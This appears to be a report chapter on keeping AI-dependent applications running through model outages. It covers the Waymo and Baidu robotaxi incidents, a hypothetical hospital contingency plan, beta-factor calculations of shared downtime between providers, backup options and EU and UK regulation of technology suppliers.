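Whether a filter should fail open or fail closed depends on which mistake does more harm. A filter that stops an agent from deleting files should fail closed, because the agent can wait. A filter that removes rude words from an internal chat can fail open. Neither rule works for a filter that looks for emergencies in patients' messages if letting a message through means putting it with the routine ones. The safe course is to treat every message as a possible emergency until someone has read it.

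Failing open also lets attackers bypass the filter by sending messages long or awkward enough to make it time out, but if the application fails closed, the same attackers can block honest users. A compromise is to hold the messages that the filter couldn't check, apply simple local rules to the others and block any sender whose messages repeatedly cause timeouts.

A model can also become unusable without returning an error. Its answers may arrive too slowly, come back empty, or be worse than usual, as Claude's were in 2025. Developers should therefore have the application switch to its simpler mode when results deteriorate, as well as when calls fail. They can track the wait for the first token, the share of answers in the required format, and how often people correct an answer or ask for a human. These measures will catch a sharp decline but not a small one.

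### Driverless cars in San Francisco

Driverless vehicles are a clear example of what happens when a machine can't get the help it needs. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. The driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, run their driving software on board, so they could still see, steer and brake. The software treats a junction with dark traffic lights as one where everyone stops and takes turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day.

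Sometimes, however, a car asks a remote employee to confirm what it plans to do. The blackout caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, says more than 1,500 cars stalled, but it probably counted stoppages, and one car can stop several times. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

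A help desk of this kind can fall behind quickly. If ten employees each take 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 20 a minute. When 30 arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour a car that has just stopped must wait 15 minutes. Waymo declined to tell the city how many cars it has for each remote employee. Its emergency hotline was overwhelmed too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

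Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the order in which employees answer requests may also matter. Some taxis were blocking others, so helping a car at the back of a jam would achieve nothing until the one in front had moved.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. The distinction is not clear-cut, because the software determined when a car would ask for help. Waymo's remedy was partly a software change that lets the company notify its cars of a regional blackout, so that they cross dark junctions without asking for help.

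This should prevent a repeat of the same backlog, but the message still has to reach the cars. Smith raises the possibility that a power failure could also take down all wireless communication. A car would then have to detect the area-wide outage itself, perhaps from several dark traffic lights in a row. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

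### Stopped cars in Wuhan and other cut-off devices

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan, according to Firstpost. The police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries. A commentary in 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud system and followed a rule to stop where they were. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Baidu had still not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

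Some of the cars stopped in the main lanes of a ring road, where other vehicles ran into them from behind. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the passengers' app still showed their trips as normal. The app may have been displaying the last status it received. If so, showing the time of the last contact would have revealed the problem. When the taxis returned to parts of the city in August, 凤凰网 reported one passenger's account that the emergency button's calls kept getting cut off and that it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service.

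Stopping is sensible for a robot arm behind a fence, but it can be deadly in fast traffic. When a driverless car can't continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Smith has pushed for years to set a minimum standard for this state, and says that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation.

Chinese regulators are moving in this direction. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that the country's first compulsory standard for such systems takes effect in July 2027 and covers remote assistance. According to the commentary on Wuhan, a late draft required cars to cope on their own when communications or remote help failed. Shanghai's rules for test vehicles, in effect since October, are stricter about staffing. *Chinese Automated Driving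 Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, says that operators must send staff to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes and employ at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. This staffing is expensive, but it makes a backlog like San Francisco's much less likely.

The same division of work suits other settings. A warehouse robot can take its list of tasks from a remote model, but it needs its own sensors and software to avoid people, put down its load and drive to a parking space. A rural clinic can record consultations on a local computer and send them for summarising when the connection returns, as long as staff can open patients' records in the meantime. A technician repairing a pump in a remote field needs the manual on the device, because a hosted chatbot can't explain it without a signal.

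### Lost skills and outage drills

A plan that relies on people works only if they can still do the work. Someone who has only corrected a model's letters for two years will probably be slower at writing one. Staff who remember the old procedure also leave, and their replacements may never have written a letter. Smith mentions that a US government advisory committee recommended in 2024 that planners study how a loss of skills or labour would affect evacuations, when a city might need drivers it no longer has.

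A team can maintain its skills by doing a small share of its work without the model every week, which also shows how long the work takes. This practice takes up some of the time that the model saves, so it makes sense only for functions that people would have to take over during an outage.

Developers should rehearse the technical side as well, first on a test system and then on the real one during a quiet hour. Blocking all calls to the model is the easiest exercise, but developers learn more by making answers arrive very slowly, break off halfway or come back empty, because programs often handle these cases badly. The exercise should also include recovery, when the queue empties and agents resume.

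Drills prepare people only for the failures they simulate, and Yandex had practised losing only one data centre. Someone also has to decide to switch to the backup, and CME did not do so during its cooling failure. A company can avoid that mistake by setting in advance how long it will wait before switching, so that nobody has to guess during the outage.

### A plan for a hospital

A hypothetical hospital uses a hosted model for five jobs. It checks prescriptions for dangerous doses and allergies with fixed rules on its own computers, and its plan forbids moving that check to the model.

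| Job | After an hour without the model | After a week | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting patients' messages by urgency | An emergency may go unread | Serious danger | Nurses read every message |
| Drafting discharge letters | Some patients leave late | 140 extra hours of doctors' time | A short template |
| Booking follow-up visits (an agent) | Little harm | Missed treatment | Clerks |
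| Summarising records before appointments | Longer appointments | Tired staff and oversights | Doctors read the latest letters |
| Answering questions about visits and parking | More phone calls | More phone calls | Stored answers |

The figure for letters assumes 120 a day and ten extra minutes for each. Nobody would notice a one-minute outage in any of these jobs, so the application first retries up to twice, from one layer only.

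1. **In the first few minutes**, the circuit breaker opens and all unsorted messages go to a nurse. A local rule moves those with phrases such as "chest pain" to the top. No rule moves a message down, because patients describe emergencies in words that a list won't contain.
2. **After 15 minutes**, the duty manager declares an outage without waiting for the provider's status page to confirm it. Patients send 60 messages an hour and a nurse can read 20, so the manager calls in two more nurses from a list of people who have agreed to help. Doctors start using the short template.
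3. **After four hours**, clerks take over the agent's unfinished bookings. They mark each one they complete, so that the agent won't book it again.
4. **After a day**, the hospital draws up a staff rota for a week and postpones meetings and other work that can wait.
5. **When the model returns**, the application sends test requests for ten minutes before it releases the queue. It deletes summaries for appointments that are over. Nurses keep reading every message until they have compared the model's sorting with their own on 50 of them.

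The hospital rehearses the first three steps twice a year, including once at night, when there are fewer nurses to call. Every ward keeps a paper copy of the plan and the telephone numbers, in case the same fault cuts off the computers that store them.

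## When does a second provider, region or local model help?

A backup model can take over during an outage only if the cause of the outage hasn't stopped the backup too. The amount of downtime a backup removes therefore depends more on what the two models share than on how reliable each one is.

### Two providers that share a tenth of their downtime

Suppose a company uses two providers, each available 99.5% of the time. Each is down for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If they fail independently, both are down at once for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year, which is about 13 minutes.

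Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime, or 4.4 hours a year, comes from causes that stop both at once, such as a fault in a cloud service they both rent. The rest of their downtime overlaps only by chance, for about 11 minutes a year. The company then has no model for about 4.6 hours a year, about 21 times as long as if the providers failed independently.

Engineers in the nuclear and railway industries use this calculation, the beta-factor model, for common-cause failures. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines beta (β) as the part of a component's failure rate that comes from shared causes. Applied to the downtime of two equally reliable providers, it gives:

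share of time both are down = βU + ((1 − β)U)²

Here U is the share of time that each provider is down, 0.005 in this example.

| Shared part of downtime (β) | Both down, per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 5% | 2.4 hours |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 20% | 8.9 hours |

Once β exceeds about 0.5%, shared causes account for most of the remaining downtime. If β is 10%, adding a third provider with the same shared causes cuts downtime by only about 11 minutes a year. A less reliable backup can do better if it has no causes of failure in common with the main provider. For example, pairing one provider with an independent model that is down 5% of the time, ten times as much as either provider, would leave the company without a model for only 2.2 hours a year.

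The formula applies β to hours of downtime, whereas ReliaSoft's definition applies it to the number of failures. The two values of β differ if shared failures last longer than others. An outage of a whole cloud region probably takes longer to repair than a fault in one model, so two providers might share 5% of their incidents but 20% of their downtime.

### How little is known about beta

Engineers often estimate β for safety equipment with a checklist from the international standard IEC 61508. The checklist covers factors such as how far apart the components are and whether the same people maintain them. No such checklist appears to exist for hosted models, and providers don't publish logs detailed enough to measure β directly.

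Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) provide the closest public evidence. They used the companies' own incident reports up to August 2024 to count the days when both services in a pair had outages. The last column of this table gives an estimate of how many such days would occur by chance, given how often the second service failed.

| Service | Days with an outage | Second service | Days when both had one | Expected by chance |
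|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | 25 | OpenAI's API | 1 | 2 |
| Claude's website | 29 | ChatGPT | 7 | 3 |
| Anthropic's API | 25 | Character.AI, a chatbot site | 0 | 2 |
| Claude's website | 29 | Anthropic's API | 24 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | 63 | OpenAI's API | 31 | 5 |

Chu and colleagues found no correlation between different companies' outages and suggest that customers can use one company's service as a backup for another's. The figures for the two APIs support this. Outages of Claude's website and ChatGPT coincided about twice as often as expected by chance, but both services fail more on weekdays, which explains some of the excess, and seven days are too few to be conclusive. Anthropic and Character.AI both used Google's cloud and never had an outage on the same day, so a shared cloud doesn't necessarily mean a high β.

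Another service from the same company is a much weaker backup than a second provider. On 24 of the 29 days when Claude's website had an outage, Anthropic's API had one too.

These counts don't give a value for β, because two outages on the same day may be hours apart. They also end before Anthropic began renting a data centre from SpaceXAI. On 3 September 2026, Claude and Grok were both returning errors for about 2 hours and 46 minutes, which is 6% of a year's downtime for a provider with 99.5% uptime. For that pair, β could be 6% in a year with one such shared outage and close to zero in a year without one. A company that needs a figure could plan for a β of 10% and check that it could also cope with 20%.

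### Looking for shared dependencies

A company can look for shared causes by tracing a request to each provider and noting who runs every system along the way.

| Dependency | What to find out | Example of an overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Which sites run the model, and who owns them | Anthropic rents Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, which makes Grok |
| Cloud | Who hosts the gateway, databases and stored files | Anthropic and Character.AI both used Google's cloud |
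| Network edge | Which company accepts the connection | Cloudflare's fault in November 2025 cut people off from ChatGPT and Claude |
| Login | Which system checks keys and passwords | The same company login may open both providers' settings pages |
| Payment | Which card, account or reseller pays | An expired card can stop both services |

The network edge is the easiest to check, because public records show which company holds an internet address. Many providers also publish lists of the subcontractors that handle customers' data. For the rest, a customer has to ask its suppliers and compare their past incident reports. Faults can also spread between systems. In June 2026, one overloaded service at OpenAI disrupted logins, the API and Codex together.

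The company should include its own systems too, especially the program that switches between providers. If every request passes through one gateway that works 99.9% of the time, the gateway alone causes nearly nine hours of downtime a year, almost twice the joint downtime of two providers with a β of 10%.

Even a careful company will miss some dependencies, because suppliers have suppliers of their own. A list of subcontractors usually doesn't identify the building that handles a particular request, and providers move work between sites without telling customers. Financial Institutions News reports that the AWS failure in Northern Virginia in October 2025 restricted access to Lloyds Banking Group's online services, the London Stock Exchange Group's data services and the UK tax authority's website.

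A company may also use a model without a contract with its developer. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) points out that banks must consider the developers behind the software they buy from others. A bank could buy customer-service programs from two rival firms, one as a backup for the other, and discover during an outage that both use the same model.

### What each backup survives

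| Backup | Survives | Fails when | Cost | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another region | A fire, power cut or network fault in one region | A fault reaches all regions | Low, unless the company reserves capacity | None |
| The same model through another cloud | Faults in the developer's own gateway, login or billing | The model itself is faulty, or the two services share a site | A second contract and some adaptation | Little |
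| Another provider | Most faults at one company | The providers share a supplier, or too many customers switch | A second contract and regular tests | Depends on the task |
| An open-weight model on owned machines | Provider outages, cut cables and the withdrawal of a service | The company's own building, power or staff fail it | High | Moderate |
| A small model on the device | The loss of every network | The device breaks or its battery runs out | Low | Large |

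Some providers move traffic between regions themselves, so customers get this protection automatically, though it may be less complete than they assume. After the outage of 23 July 2026, OpenAI promised to run more of its critical services in several regions, improve automatic traffic shifting and test its recovery from losing a region more often.

Using the same model through another cloud is the least disruptive way to switch suppliers. Anthropic offers Claude through its own API, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and runs it on three kinds of chip. Prompts written for Claude should work almost unchanged on all three services. The variety of chips gives some protection against bugs tied to one of them, such as the 2025 misconfiguration on Google's TPUs that put Thai words into English answers, but a flaw in the weights would affect every service that runs them.

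A second provider protects against more, including a developer closing the customer's account or withdrawing a model. It also takes more work, because the customer has to check that a different model does the job acceptably.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody can switch off a copy that a company already has. The hardware it needs depends mainly on its size. Kimi K2.6, the trillion-weight model in Epoch AI's example, takes up 500 gigabytes at half a byte per weight. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves some room for the KV cache. Such a server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, too much for an ordinary office socket. A 70-billion-weight model compressed to the same degree takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a single GPU.

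The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. This gap may hardly matter for summaries, letters and customers' questions, since many applications ran well on the closed models of a few months ago. It matters most for long agent tasks that only the newest models can complete reliably. Companies should measure the gap on their own work, because a model that scores almost as well on public benchmarks can still do badly on one firm's insurance forms.

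Keeping a server idle until an outage is expensive. If a server costs $300,000, lasts four years and is used only during 44 hours of outages a year, each of those hours costs about $1,700, before electricity and staff. The company can reduce this waste by giving the server routine work, such as overnight summaries, that can be interrupted during an outage. A company that owns its machines is also responsible for patching and isolating the inference engine. It could instead rent the open model from a hosting company and pay only for what it uses, but it would then depend again on someone else having available chips.

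A small model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, so it fits on many laptops and some phones. The device must read all 4 gigabytes to write each token. If its memory supplies 100 gigabytes a second, it writes at most 25 tokens a second, which is fast enough to keep up with a reader. Such a model can sort messages, pick out names and dates, or draft a short reply, but it makes more mistakes than a large model and handles long documents poorly. The hospital in the earlier example could use one to move urgent messages up the nurses' queue, as long as the model never moved a message down.

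Developers can combine these backups according to how much harm an outage would do. An application for drafting e-mails might need only access to the same model through another cloud, while a clinic with an unreliable connection might need a small local model but no second provider.

### What goes wrong during a switch

A backup provider may lack the capacity to serve many customers who switch to it at once. If two providers normally carry equal traffic and the second runs at 80% of its capacity, it can absorb only a quarter of the first provider's traffic before it is full. The real limit is lower because the new customers' prompts aren't in the second provider's cache and at first need a full prefill.

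*Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) reports that outside monitoring also showed a shorter rise in failures of Google's Gemini API on 3 September 2026. Customers switching from the other services could have caused it, but no public evidence shows the cause.

An unused backup account may also allow only a fraction of the traffic a company needs, because providers often set higher rate limits for customers who have spent more. Reserved capacity solves this, but the company pays for it all year. It is cheaper to switch only the most important functions to the backup and queue requests for the rest.

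Prompts tuned to one model may work badly on another. The second model might add a polite sentence before the data that a program expects, or call a tool with a date in the wrong format. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so a contract that just fits within one model's limit may be too long for another's. Search by meaning relies on lists of numbers that a model produces from text, and one model's lists can't be compared with another's. The company must therefore build a second search index beforehand, because converting a million documents during an outage would take too long.

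It is hard to switch an agent to another provider in the middle of a task. The first provider may have hidden its model's reasoning, leaving the second model with a record of the actions but not the reasons for them. Developers can limit the confusion by switching only after a completed step and giving the new model the task's saved state.

The two models may also refuse different requests. The backup might turn away a nurse who asks about a lethal dose in order to avoid it, or give a customer advice that the company had relied on the main model to withhold. Developers can test for both problems with past requests, including some that the main model refused and some that it only just allowed. The company's own rules about what the application may do should be kept outside the model so that they still apply after a switch.

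Many switches fail for simpler reasons, such as an expired key, a retired model name or a firewall that blocks the new address. If one switch in ten fails and the company has to wait out the outage, it loses about 4.4 hours a year, as much as it would from a β of 10%. Slow switching also adds downtime. Chu and colleagues recorded a failure at Anthropic every 5.22 days on average, or about 70 a year. If each one stopped an application for the five minutes it took to notice and switch, the application would be down for nearly six hours a year, though many of those failures were only partial.

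Sending a small share of ordinary traffic, perhaps 5%, to the backup all year reveals most of these faults while they are still harmless and keeps the second account active. It doesn't show whether the backup could handle the full load, so the company has to test that separately, with the provider's knowledge.

### When a site is destroyed

Unlike a brief outage, a fire or a drone strike may leave a company unable to get its old system back, so it needs to decide in advance how long it can manage without the system and how much recent data it can tolerate losing. Planners call these limits the recovery time objective and the recovery point objective. A shop might accept two days without its chatbot and the loss of a day's conversations, while a bank can't accept losing even one confirmed payment.

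How often a company should copy its data depends on how much it can tolerate losing. A failure can lose up to 24 hours of work with nightly backups, but usually only a few seconds with continuous copying. To lose nothing, the system must wait for the distant site to confirm each change before telling the user it is saved. Over 2,000 kilometres, this adds at least 20 milliseconds to every change. Continuous copying also spreads mistakes, because a deletion at one site soon reaches the other. The company therefore also needs some older copies that neither staff nor intruders can alter.

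When an application uses a hosted model, the provider looks after the weights, but the customer needs to keep copies of its own prompts, documents, conversations, test questions and saved agent state. Customers usually can't download a closed model they have had fine-tuned, so they should also keep the training examples to repeat the fine-tuning elsewhere.

A backup in another availability zone of the same region may be too close, as the strikes on AWS in the Gulf showed. Companies that must keep their data inside a small country will find it difficult to put a backup far enough away. Bahrain's main island is about 50 kilometres long, so an attacker who could reach one site there could also reach any other.

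As a compromise, a company can store an encrypted copy of its records abroad and keep the key at home, if the law permits. This protects the data from destruction but doesn't keep the application running, because a model abroad can't process the records unless someone decrypts them there. The company can shorten the interruption by running an open-weight model at a second site in its own country.

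A government can also keep data abroad under a treaty, as Estonia does with copies of important state records in Luxembourg. The treaty protects the site much like an embassy. Few private companies have such an arrangement, but a company can ask its regulator beforehand whether it may move data in an emergency, and to which countries. If it may not, the shortest outage it can plan for is the time it takes to rebuild at home.

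### What financial regulators require

EU law requires banks to plan for failures at their technology suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for financial firms, from banks and insurers to crypto companies, on managing technology risks, reporting incidents, testing systems and dealing with suppliers. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, any outside company that provides these firms with information and communication technology (ICT) services counts as a third-party provider. A bank that builds on a hosted model therefore has to manage that dependency, whoever the provider is.

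The EU directly supervises suppliers only if the authorities designate them as critical. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities began by collecting the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. In November 2025, they designated 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Each company's lead supervisor can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations, and the law allows fines in some circumstances.

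Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining, but the officials gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter. A provider can also apply for the status voluntarily, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

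The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". In late 2025, after the AWS outage, members of Parliament's Treasury Committee asked officials why the government hadn't yet designated any. In January 2026, the committee recommended that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

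The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. None is a specialist AI developer, though the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says more companies may follow. Designated providers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* adds that these providers must assess their own compliance every year and that financial firms will have to report more about their suppliers from 2027.

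Both regimes already cover some hosted models indirectly, because banks can use models through designated cloud companies. The UK regulators' powers cover only services that matter to the whole financial sector, so a particular model on Google's or Microsoft's cloud may fall outside them. Banks remain responsible for their own backups in either case. UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, says the Bank of England also expects resilience from important suppliers that the government hasn't designated.

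Supervision has practical limits too. According to PayTechLaw, the EU has about 30 staff to supervise 19 very large companies. The EU may still have limited control over cloud providers, even though its list includes some of their European subsidiaries (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*). Oversight is clearly needed, since outside suppliers caused a third of the ICT failures in the first annual DORA report (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

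Regulators can find shared dependencies more easily than individual customers can, because they can compare the contracts of thousands of firms. They could see, for instance, that 20 banks all name the same provider as their backup, which none of the 20 would know. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record industry members' warnings that a provider's outage could spread through the financial system within minutes and that testing for this might require several firms to take part together. A small survey of the members' professional contacts suggested that banks have few alternatives for models and chips. If that is right, many banks' plans rely on the same spare capacity, and testing one bank at a time won't reveal that there isn't enough for all of them.
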